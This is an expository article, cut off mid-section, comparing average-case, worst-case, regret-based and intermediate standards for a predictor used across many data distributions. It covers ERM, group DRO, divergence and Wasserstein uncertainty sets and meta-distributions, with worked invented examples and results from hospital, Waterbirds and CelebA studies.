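# Average, worst-case and intermediate standards for a predictor that must serve many data distributions

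## One predictor, many data distributions: why "good on all of them" is ambiguous

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray or a patient's blood results, and returns a guess about an outcome. The standard theory assumes that the training examples and the cases the predictor is later used on all come from one probability distribution, but often they don't. For example, hundreds of US hospitals run versions of the same sepsis alarm, and ecologists use one classifier to identify animals in photographs from many camera traps. Researchers in several fields (domain generalisation, distributionally robust optimisation, group fairness, multi-distribution learning) are looking for a universal predictor, meaning one that does well on every distribution it has to serve. But "does well on every distribution" has no settled meaning, because a predictor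 has a separate error rate on each distribution and there are several reasonable ways to combine those rates into one score.

Suppose a company wants to sell one diagnostic model to many hospitals, whose data differ. For microscope slides of tissue, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining procedures, scanner hardware, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of variation. Patients differ too. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed a widely used sepsis alarm at four US health systems and found a baseline sepsis rate of 2.2% at one and 7.1% at another.

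An *environment* is one such data distribution, here one hospital's. (Papers also write "domain", "group" or just "distribution".) A *loss* ℓ puts a number on a single prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the input X and the outcome Y follow e's distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. A predictor's *risk profile* is the list of its risks, one per environment.

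The profile depends on the loss, sometimes drastically. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) took X-ray classifiers built on one institution's data (NIH) and ran them on data from elsewhere. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On the findings that NIH shares with a second dataset, CheXpert, one network's average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824. But a clinic needs a yes-or-no answer, which requires a cut-off on the score, and the cut-offs tuned at NIH worked poorly on the new data. The share of true edema cases that the same network caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, while for some other findings the share rose. Whether a model "works at both hospitals" therefore depends on the loss, which has to be chosen before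 considering how to combine results across hospitals.

The company has records from some hospitals and hopes to sell to others. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a set of training environments inside a larger set of all possible environments, where the larger set is the real target. The default training method, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools all n training records and chooses the f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). ERM ignores the boundaries between hospitals, so a hospital that supplies half the records gets half the weight.

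A predictor's performance can be uneven even across the hospitals that supplied its training data. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) pooled records from four hospitals to predict which antibiotics an infection would resist. The AUROC ranged from 0.610 to 0.873 across 28 combinations of antibiotic and hospital. These figures come from new patients at hospitals that contributed training data, so they don't measure how the model would do at a fifth hospital.

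### The ranking that needs no further choice

If Rₑ(f) ≤ Rₑ(g) in every environment e, then f is at least as good as g. If the inequality is also strict in at least one environment, f *dominates* g. This comparison is uncontroversial because switching from g to f makes no hospital worse off, so nobody has to decide how much one hospital matters relative to another.

The sepsis alarm comes close to a real case of dominance. Wong and colleagues compared the alarm's second version with its first and found the second better at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. (AUROC is a score where higher is better, so the inequalities flip.) This is not quite dominance between two single predictors, because each health system had fine-tuned the new version on its own past patients.

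Usually, no single predictor dominates all the others. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* reports how well five algorithms predicted death among covid-19 patients at five hospitals. TabPFN came first or tied for first at four hospitals but came last at the fifth, with an AUROC of 0.82 against CatBoost's 0.90. Neither dominates the other. CatBoost dominates XGBoost and LightGBM, since it is at least as good as each of them at every hospital and better at one or more, but dominance doesn't rank the other eight of the ten possible pairs. Random forest, CatBoost and TabPFN are therefore all undominated. The AUROCs are rounded to two decimals, and the researchers trained each algorithm afresh at each hospital, so the results describe training methods rather than single fixed models.

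Dominance is a *partial order*, meaning that it ranks some pairs of predictors and leaves others unranked. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) makes the same point about accuracy and fairness. A predictor that no other predictor dominates is *Pareto-efficient*, and there are normally many of these. Adding an environment can break a ranking between two predictors, but it can never create one if each already beats the other somewhere. If a fair coin decided which of two predictors did better at each hospital, one of them would win at all five hospitals only one time in sixteen. Real results aren't random in this way, and a much better model may well win everywhere, as the new sepsis alarm did. The difficulty arises when a developer has discarded the bad candidates and has to choose among decent ones.

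### Three predictors, five environments

Here is an invented example, with five environments that count equally and three candidate predictors.

| Predictor | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Env. 5 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

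No predictor dominates another. A has the lowest risk in the first four environments and the highest in the fifth. B's ranking is the reverse, and C lies between them in all five.

The *average-case standard* ranks predictors by the weighted mean of their risks, which makes A best. The *worst-case standard*, also called minimax, ranks them by their largest risk, which makes B best. C is second under both. A's mean risk is only 0.02 lower than C's, while its risk in the fifth environment is 0.40 higher. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to people in the fifth environment and how likely the predictor is to end up there, which the table doesn't show.

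More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the risks in the table are already exact, as though somebody had tested each predictor on infinitely many patients. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) distinguish uncertainty that comes from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from uncertainty about where the model will run, and so about which notion of generalisation to aim for. More data from the training hospitals does not reduce the second kind. They also prove that a learner who knows only that the true distribution lies in some set can prefer f to g exactly when f dominates g, meaning that f's risk is no higher than g's under every distribution in the set. Any further preference requires a judgement, which they treat as normative. A risk-averse user may want the worst-case standard, while a user who knows the deployment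 site well may prefer an average.

With a single distribution, developers agree on the target even if they fail to reach it. The target is the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, the one with the lowest risk any function can reach. If the predictor outputs probabilities and the expected loss is lowest when those probabilities are the true ones, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the true conditional probability P(y | x). *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) examines how this target changes with a set of distributions. The natural extension is one conditional probability per distribution, but a single predictor can't output all of them. The target therefore depends on which notion of universality the developer adopts, and the paper lists averages, worst cases and interpolations between the two as notions already in use.

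### When the conflict goes away

The standards don't always disagree. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe an "aligned" case in which one allowed predictor has the lowest achievable risk in every distribution of the set. That predictor also has the lowest average risk and the lowest worst-case risk, so the choice of standard doesn't matter. A company could hope for this if its hospitals differed only in which patients they see, with the same link between a patient's record and the diagnosis everywhere, and if its model were flexible enough to capture that link.

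Either of the last two conditions can fail. If 2% of patients with a certain record have sepsis at one hospital and 7% of patients with the same record have it at another, no single output is right for both. And a model that is too simple has to fit some patients better at the expense of others, even when the relationship between record and sepsis risk is the same everywhere. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this conflict, in which the best benchmark predictor for one group may do poorly on another but the learner must still produce one rule for all of them.

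If the input includes the hospital's name, a flexible model can give different answers at different hospitals, and the conflict largely disappears. This helps less than one would hope. At a new hospital, the model has no history to draw on. In *ARMD-Predict*, giving the pooled model the hospital's identity changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001, so there was little to gain even at known hospitals. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for each predictor. Sun and colleagues study groups that are overlapping subsets of the inputs (the over-60s, women, people with diabetes), so the input always shows which groups a person belongs to. One could then fit a separate predictor for each combination of memberships, but they prove a lower bound showing that this performs poorly when there are many groups. Known methods that share data across the groups have guarantees that weaken only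 logarithmically as the number of groups grows.

### Three choices inside one phrase

A developer who promises a model that is "good on all of them" has made at least three decisions: which environments count, whether to measure performance in each by raw risk or something else, and how to combine those measurements. These decisions are easy to confuse because a paper's objective function usually fixes all three in one line.

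Changing which environments count, or how much weight each gets, can change which predictor is best even if the predictors stay the same. Without the fifth environment in the table, A dominates C and C dominates B, so the choice is no longer ambiguous. If the fifth environment instead gets a third of the total weight, perhaps because a third of the patients are there, the weighted means become 0.37 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.32 for C, and C becomes best on average.

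A worst-case standard takes the worst case over a collection of distributions called the *uncertainty set*. Singh and colleagues list several versions from the literature: all distributions within some distance of the training data, all mixtures of the training environments, or all distributions that could result from interventions on a shared causal system. Eastwood and colleagues point out that with data from only some environments, one can't minimise the worst case over all possible environments without restricting how the rest may differ. They assume a *meta-distribution*, a probability distribution over environments from which both the training hospitals and the future ones are drawn, so some hospitals are more likely than others.

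In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) treat the general problem of combining risks as choosing an aggregation function, which turns a predictor's whole risk profile into one number. They require only that a higher risk in any group count against the predictor. The mean and the maximum are two such functions, and quantiles and tail averages lie between them.

We can't use dominance to choose among these functions, because most of them select predictors that nothing dominates. Han and colleagues therefore compare criteria by their axioms. Dominance does expose one weakness of the maximum. A predictor D with risks (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35) dominates B, yet both have a maximum of 0.35, so the worst-case standard alone ranks them equally. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) deals with this by first discarding every dominated classifier, then minimising the largest group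 risk among the rest.

*Raw risk or regret.* Some environments are harder than others, so a high risk may be unavoidable. *Regret* accounts for this by subtracting the lowest risk that any allowed predictor reaches in that environment. If A, B and C are the only predictors allowed, their largest regrets are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, so C is best, although it was not best in either of the earlier comparisons. Using regret instead of risk doesn't change the ranking by a mean with fixed weights, because it lowers every predictor's score by the same amount, but it can change which predictor has the lowest maximum.

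In the covid-19 figures from *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, the best algorithm depends on how worst-case performance is measured. TabPFN has the highest worst-hospital AUROC, 0.72. But random forest has the smallest maximum shortfall from the best algorithm at each hospital, 0.03, compared with 0.05 for CatBoost and 0.08 for TabPFN. Gaps this small may be noise (one hospital had only 38 deaths), so they don't justify choosing random forest.

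Researchers also mix up risk and regret. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for finding a predictor that stays valid across all environments. Agarwal and Zhang read the original proposal as minimising pooled risk subject to a cap on regret in each training environment, and note that some later papers formalised the same method as minimising worst-case raw risk.

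## Averaging over environments

If Q is a probability distribution over environments, the average-case standard favours the f that minimises

E_{e∼Q}[Rₑ(f)].

For a finite list of environments this is a weighted sum, Σ wₑRₑ(f), with non-negative weights wₑ that add up to 1.

A predictor's average risk is also its risk on a single distribution, the mixture of all the hospitals in the proportions Q. We can sample from this mixture by picking a hospital at random according to Q and drawing one patient from it, without recording which hospital it was. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note that this makes minimising average error much like standard learning from one distribution. The main difference is that the training data are sorted by environment, which makes some learning problems computationally easier.

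The best unrestricted predictor is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture. If it outputs probabilities, it outputs

P_Q(y | x) = Σ wₑ pₑ(x) Pₑ(y | x) / Σ wₑ pₑ(x),

where pₑ(x) measures how common the input x is in environment e. (Information theorists use the same kind of mixture as a forecast.) Take the patients whose identical records meant a 2% chance of sepsis at one hospital and 7% at another. If the hospitals have equal weight and the record is equally common at both, the best output is 4.5%. If the record is four times as common at the second hospital, the best output is 6%.

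### Drawing environments, then data

The meta-distribution model of domain generalisation comes from Blanchard, Lee and Scott's *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). Their example was flow cytometry, in which a machine measures several attributes of each cell in a blood sample. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist must mark by hand which cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is an environment. The model draws each patient's distribution independently from the meta-distribution, then draws cells independently from that patient's distribution.

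Their predictor can also use the new patient's unlabelled cells before classifying them, so it is a function of both the input x and the environment's whole input distribution. This hardly mattered in their small experiment. After training on 10 patients, the predictor misclassified 2.29% of the cells from 25 other patients, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on pooled data.

Knowing the environment can matter a great deal, though. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built artificial environments whose points fill an ellipse, and the ellipse's tilt determines the labels. Pooling did no better than guessing, whether they used 16 environments or 256. The method that could infer the tilt from unlabelled points did far better, and improved with more data. No predictor that sees one point at a time could have achieved a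 low average risk here, and changing the standard wouldn't have helped.

### Few environments, or few records in each

A developer who estimates average risk from training data can go wrong because the sample has too few environments or because it has too few records in each. Blanchard and colleagues bound the two errors separately. With probability at least 1−δ, and for every predictor in a class of limited complexity, the gap between average training loss and true average risk is at most

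A(2 + √log(1/δ))/√N + B·E[n^(−α/2)].

N is the number of training environments, and n is the number of records in one of them. A and B are constants that depend on the loss and the class, and α is 1 for the common Gaussian-type kernels. Collecting more records at the same hospitals shrinks only the second term. The developer needs four times as many hospitals to halve the first term.

The second term is there because their method has to estimate each environment's input distribution from a sample. For one fixed predictor that ignores the input distribution, the arithmetic is simpler. Let τ² be the variance of its risk across environments and σ² the average variance of its loss within an environment. With n records from each of N environments, the estimated average has variance

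(τ² + σ²/n)/N.

Suppose the error rate averages 20% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing on 1,000 records from each of ten hospitals estimates that average with a standard error of 3.2 points, and unlimited records from the same ten hospitals would still leave it at 3.2. Spreading the same 10,000 records over 100 hospitals reduces it to 1.1. If the records were independent draws from the mixture, the standard error would be 0.4, so a developer who ignores the grouping will be much too confident in the estimate.

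Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar result for their whole method. Its average risk approaches the lowest achievable as the number of environments grows, even if each environment supplies only a bounded number of records, provided the test samples are of the same kind. When each of the N environments has far more than N records, their bound suggests that keeping only about N from each reduces accuracy only slightly.

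Guarantees that need an accurate estimate in every environment are more demanding than guarantees about an average, where errors in different environments can cancel. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) sets a minimum number of training environments and a minimum number of records in each. The minimum number of records rises with the minimum number of environments, because the estimates must be accurate in all the environments at once.

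### Pooled and equal weights

Pooled ERM weights each environment by its share of the records. The objective of Blanchard and colleagues instead averages the loss within each environment, then weights all environments equally. The two objectives can lead to different choices of predictor, as an invented example shows.

| Predictor | Hospital 1 (8,000 records) | Hospital 2 (1,000 records) | Hospital 3 (1,000 records) | Pooled mean | Equal-weight mean |
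|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.233 |
| G | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.183 |

Pooled ERM picks F and equal weighting picks G. F wins whenever hospital 1 has more than two-thirds of the weight.

If an environment's sample size is unrelated to how it behaves, the two averages converge to the same value as the number of environments grows. They still differ if large hospitals differ systematically from small ones, for instance because the large ones treat sicker patients. Equal weighting also makes the estimate noisier. In the table, it puts two-thirds of the weight on 2,000 of the developer's 10,000 records. If losses vary equally within each hospital, the equal-weight mean is as noisy as a plain mean of about 4,200 records.

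The weights can reflect how often each environment will occur in deployment, how much errors there matter, or the product of the two. If hospital 1 will supply 80% of future patients, its frequency weight should be 0.8, whatever its share of the training data. A missed case may do more harm at a hospital with no intensive care unit, so that hospital could get a larger importance weight.

The third is ignorance. A developer who doesn't know where the model will run may give every environment the same weight, but the result then depends on how the developer lists the environments. If hospital 1 has five campuses and each counts as an environment, hospital 1 gets five-sevenths of the weight and F again has the better average, even though the patients and predictors are the same.

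### The case for the average

If hospital e will supply a share wₑ of the next M patients, the expected total loss is M Σ wₑRₑ(f). A developer who knows these shares and wants as few errors as possible overall should therefore minimise the weighted average.

Small errors in the weights can raise the average risk only slightly. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, training with weights vₑ when the true ones are wₑ raises the average risk by at most Σ|wₑ − vₑ| above the best achievable. Moving five percentage points of weight from one hospital to another therefore raises it by at most 0.10, and usually by much less, because the risks of good predictors differ by much less than 1.

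The average is also easy to estimate. The loss on one record, drawn at random with the right weights, is an unbiased estimate of it, so standard training software works unchanged. Finding the maximum is harder because the developer has to estimate each environment's risk accurately enough to tell which is largest.

### What a low mean can hide

Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier with an average error of 0.25 might make no mistakes in three-quarters of the environments and get everything wrong in the rest. The next section covers experiments in which ERM performed poorly on minority groups.

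The mean does limit how many environments can have high risk. If risks are non-negative, the share of environments with risk t or more can't exceed the mean divided by t. A mean error of 0.25 allows up to half the environments to have error rates of 0.5 or more, while a mean of 0.01 allows at most 2%, which could still be several hospitals out of several hundred. The objection is therefore strongest when even good predictors make many errors.

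Giving neglected environments more weight helps if the developer knows in advance which ones they are, but no fixed weights can express a general preference for evenness. Suppose there are four environments, and the developer prefers a risk of 0.25 in all of them to a risk of 1 in any one of them and 0 in the others. The even profile has a mean risk of 0.25 under any weights, while the profile that fails in environment e has a mean risk of wₑ. The weighted mean would therefore match the developer's preference only if all four weights exceeded 0.25, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

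### Does a meta-distribution bring back the single distribution?

Another objection concerns Q itself. A developer who considers a set of distributions doesn't know which one the model will be used on. Singh and colleagues cite a 1991 argument by the statistician Peter Walley that putting a probability distribution over that set removes this ignorance by assumption. On his view, probabilities commit a person to certain actions, such as accepting certain bets. Somebody who acts on Q and on the probabilities within each environment must bet on the next case as though it came from a single distribution, the mixture, or else behave incoherently. Singh and colleagues conclude that assuming a meta-distribution amounts to the standard assumption that training and deployment data share a distribution.

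This is right for a single prediction about a case from an unknown environment, and the equality of average risk and mixture risk states it formally. But it goes too far for a batch of cases. Cells from one patient are related in a way that independent draws from the mixture are not, which is why the ellipse experiment could succeed. A meta-distribution also keeps the spread of risks across environments, which a developer can use to judge a predictor. For example, Dwork and colleagues assume a meta-distribution and require the error to be below a threshold in all but a small fraction of environments.

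In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine a meta-distribution with a worst case. They study decisions such as how much of a new coffee to stock when it has no sales history. They assume that the demand distributions of the new and existing products are independent draws from one meta-distribution. Their method learns a region that contains most of the known distributions, then minimises the worst expected loss within it. The user sets a parameter ν, the largest fraction of known distributions that the region may leave out. For a slightly enlarged region, they bound the probability that a new distribution falls outside by ν plus terms that shrink like 1/√M, where M is the number of known distributions. As in the averaging results, the guarantee improves with more known distributions, even if the sample from each stays small.

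They tested this on sales of five coffee products, treating each in turn as new. Their method, which planned for a worst case, had an average cost of 86.1 over the five products, compared with 88.5 for pooling. This can happen because four products are a poor sample from which to estimate an average over all products. The evidence is weak, though, because the products came from one small chain and the researchers chose the settings that gave the best overall results, while pooling has no comparable setting to adjust.

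### Averaging without a meta-distribution

Part of the case for ERM survives when nobody is willing to name a Q. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study a game with many rounds. In each round the player chooses a predictor, and then an adversary chooses a test environment, which can be any mixture of a fixed set of distributions. The player's loss is the predictor's exact risk there. The score is *cumulative regret*, the player's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. (This differs from the regret defined earlier, which compares a predictor with the best one for each environment separately.)

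They assume a strongly convex loss, which curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single minimum. They prove that an adversary can force cumulative regret over T rounds to grow at least as fast as log T, even against a player who knows all the distributions in advance. ERM, which here minimises the sum of the risks in all past rounds, achieves that rate, so no algorithm improves on it by more than a constant factor. The sum gives environments equal weight however many records each supplied. The lower bound becomes zero if one predictor is best in every environment, as in Agarwal and Zhang's "aligned" case.

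The achievable regret changes if the adversary may extrapolate by giving some distributions slightly negative weights while keeping the total at 1. An adversary who sees each choice before responding can make regret grow in proportion to T, whatever the player does. An adversary who must fix the whole sequence in advance can still force regret to grow at least like √T. A version of ERM with random noise added to its objective matches that rate, but only if the player can solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general.

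These results don't carry over directly to neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their parameters. They also don't make ERM the right choice for someone who cares about the worst round. The adversary picks the worst sequence, but the score adds up losses over time, so a very high loss in a rare environment adds little to the total. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that in a one-round game, the adversary gains nothing from mixing and can play the environment where the predictor's risk is highest. For predictor A from the earlier table, which is the best of the three on average, that is the fifth environment.

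## Minimising the worst case

The worst-case standard judges every predictor as if an adversary who had seen it chose where to deploy it. The predictor it favours solves

min_f sup_{P′∈𝒰} E_{(X,Y)∼P′}[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where 𝒰 is the uncertainty set and "sup" is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if there is no maximum. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing 𝒰. If it is too small, it leaves out the hospital where the model ends up. If it is too large, the predictor gives up accuracy to guard against hospitals that don't exist. Most methods use either a list of known environments or a ball of distributions around the training data.

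### A list of environments and their mixtures

A developer with labelled data from k environments can minimise the worst-case risk across them, maxₑ Rₑ(f). This is called *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Training requires knowing which environment each record came from, but the finished predictor doesn't need that information.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the uncertainty set more broadly, as every mixture of the listed environments. This covers a clinic that draws patients from all the known hospitals in unknown proportions. The larger set gives the same objective, for the same reason that the adversary in Rosenfeld and colleagues' one-round game gained nothing from mixing. A mixture's risk is a weighted mean of the listed risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals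 the largest when all the weight is on the worst environment. The maximum risk over mixtures therefore equals the maximum over the listed environments for every f, and the same predictor minimises both.

Environments outside the mixtures get no such guarantee. Any mixture of a hospital with a 2.2% sepsis rate and one with a 7.1% rate has a rate between the two, so a hospital with a 10% rate is outside the mixtures. A hospital with a 5% rate is also outside them if the same symptoms point to a different diagnosis there.

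The guarantee extends a little further under extra assumptions. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, consider squared error when every environment has the same distribution of inputs and the same amount of noise. The worst-case error over the listed environments is then also an upper bound on the error in any environment whose mean outcome, as a function of the input, is a weighted average of those in the list. This fails without equal noise, because a new environment could be noisier than any on the list.

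Some evidence suggests that worst-case training helps in unlisted environments. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) studied principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few while keeping as much of their variance as possible. They fitted it to measurements of carbon, water and energy exchange between ecosystems and the atmosphere in some climate regions, then tested it on others. A worst-case version based on regret kept 16.6% more variance in the worst unseen region than pooling did (the median over 20 ways of splitting the regions). It kept 25.6% more in the worst training region, but 7.5% less on average over the training regions.

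### A ball around the training distribution

If the records carry no environment labels, the developer can instead take 𝒰 to be every distribution within some distance of the training distribution P. One common measure of distance is an f-divergence, which gives the set of all P′ with

E_P[f(p′(X,Y)/p(X,Y))] ≤ δ.

Here p and p′ are the densities of P and P′, f is a fixed convex function with f(1) = 0, unrelated to the predictor f, and δ sets the size of the ball. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, rewrite the problem as a game in which the adversary multiplies each record's loss by a weight p′/p. The weights must average 1, and δ limits how uneven they can be.

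Such an adversary can make existing kinds of cases more common but can't introduce new ones. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises the Kullback–Leibler ball, among others, for this reason. If P gives no probability to temperatures above 40 °C, no such ball around P, however large, contains a hospital where some patients have higher temperatures.

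A Wasserstein ball can contain that hospital's distribution. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Shifting 1% of patients from 39 °C to 41 °C takes 0.02 degrees of work. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a ball of radius 0 around the training records gives the ordinary sample average. A large enough radius includes every distribution over the possible cases, and then only the worst case matters.

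The developer has to pick an intermediate radius, and sometimes no radius is good. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, construct an example in which the squared distance from the centre of the ball to the true distribution is 0.03396. A misleading distribution, which omits part of the true one's range, is slightly closer at 0.03329. Any ball that contains the true distribution therefore contains the misleading one, and the predictor has to be trained against both. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar complaint about divergence balls in general, that very small ones act as a mild regulariser and larger ones can produce a model optimised for implausible distributions.

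### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu and colleagues found another problem with divergence balls. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the ball doesn't change which classifier is best, except where the adversary can push the error rate to 1.

The adversary's best move is to raise the weight of all the errors equally and lower the weight of everything else. What it gains depends only on how many errors there are. For f(t) = (t−1)², a classifier with error rate R has a worst-case error rate of

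R + √(δR(1−R)),

until this reaches 1, and the expression rises with R throughout that range.

For example, suppose classifier H misclassifies 5% of a group that contains 90% of the patients and 55% of the remaining group, for an overall error rate of 10%. Classifier J misclassifies 12% of each group. With δ = 1, the worst-case error rates over the ball are 40% for H and 44.5% for J, so H is better by this standard, as it is under ERM. Under group DRO, the worst-case error rates are 55% for H and 12% for J, so J is better. The ball's adversary can single out every mistake regardless of group, so the concentration of H's mistakes in a small group doesn't affect its score.

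In practice, developers train classifiers with a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that this doesn't restore robustness in general. If any function is allowed, some solution of the robust problem makes the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution. For restricted models with a single numerical output, including neural networks, any solution that robust training can converge to is also one that ERM can converge to under a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily, so a few mislabelled records can distort the model more.

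Regression is different because the same loss can be used for training and testing. Robust training can then provide the intended robustness, though it remains sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting how the distribution may shift, and a list of groups is one such restriction. The group DRO adversary can't single out one mislabelled record, but it can still concentrate on a whole environment with noisy outcomes.

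### The group DRO algorithm

For a model with parameters θ, group DRO solves

min_θ max_q Σ qₑRₑ(θ),

where the weights qₑ are non-negative and add up to 1. Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat three steps:

1. Pick an environment e uniformly at random and draw one record from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that record, multiply qₑ by exp(η_q ℓ), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
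3. Take a gradient step on that record, scaled by the environment's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ qₑ∇ℓ.

The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the weights and the model change.

In this invented example, the model predicts the same number θ for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 in environment 1, which supplies 80% of the data, and always 1 in environment 2. ERM picks θ = 0.2, with risks of 0.04 in environment 1 and 0.64 in environment 2. Minimising the worst-case risk gives θ = 0.5, with a risk of 0.25 in both. Group DRO starts at the ERM solution, with η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1.

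In the first update, the algorithm draws from environment 2, where the loss is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The weight of environment 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^0.64 = 0.948, and rescaling makes the weights 0.345 and 0.655. The gradient is 2(0.2 − 1) = −1.6, so θ becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.655 × 1.6 = 0.305.

In the second update, the algorithm draws from environment 1, where the loss is 0.305² = 0.093. Environment 1's weight goes from 0.345 to 0.379, and rescaling makes the two weights 0.367 and 0.633. The gradient is 2 × 0.305 = 0.61, so θ becomes 0.305 − 0.1 × 0.367 × 0.61 = 0.282.

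The second update raised the weight of environment 1 even though the model does well there, because step 2 can only raise the weight of the environment it has just drawn. Over both updates, however, the weight of environment 2 relative to environment 1 grew by a factor of e^(0.64−0.093), or about 1.7. If this continues, θ moves towards 0.5 and may overshoot it. Environment 1 would then have the higher loss and gain weight. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of θ over all T steps. For convex losses, the expected gap between that average's worst-case risk and the lowest achievable worst-case risk shrinks like 1/√T.

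An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) presents a newer variant that changes step 3. It fills each training batch with records from the groups in proportion to their weights, so the gradients need no scaling. A small group with a high weight then contributes many records to a batch, which makes the updates less noisy than multiplying the gradients of a few records by a large number.

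### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, placing most waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Each combination of label and attribute is a group, so both datasets have four groups.

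They fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, with ERM and with group DRO. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
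| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference to worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The network was large enough to classify almost every training image correctly, including those in the rarest group. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, the average and the maximum are both close to their minimum, so the two objectives no longer favour different models. The poor worst-group accuracy appeared only on new images. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, but it was still 20 points below average accuracy.

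Strong regularisation brought the conflict back. With the penalty on large parameter values raised from its usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, the network could no longer fit every training image. ERM then fitted the rare cases poorly, with a training accuracy of 35.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so most of group DRO's training gains carried over to new images. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

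Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training records in the group and C is a tunable constant. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Is rebalancing enough?

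A simpler remedy is to sample equally often from every group and otherwise train as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ERM and group DRO after tuning all three for worst-group accuracy on validation data. One of their tasks was MultiNLI, in which the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant attribute in this task is the presence of a word such as "never", which is common in contradictions.

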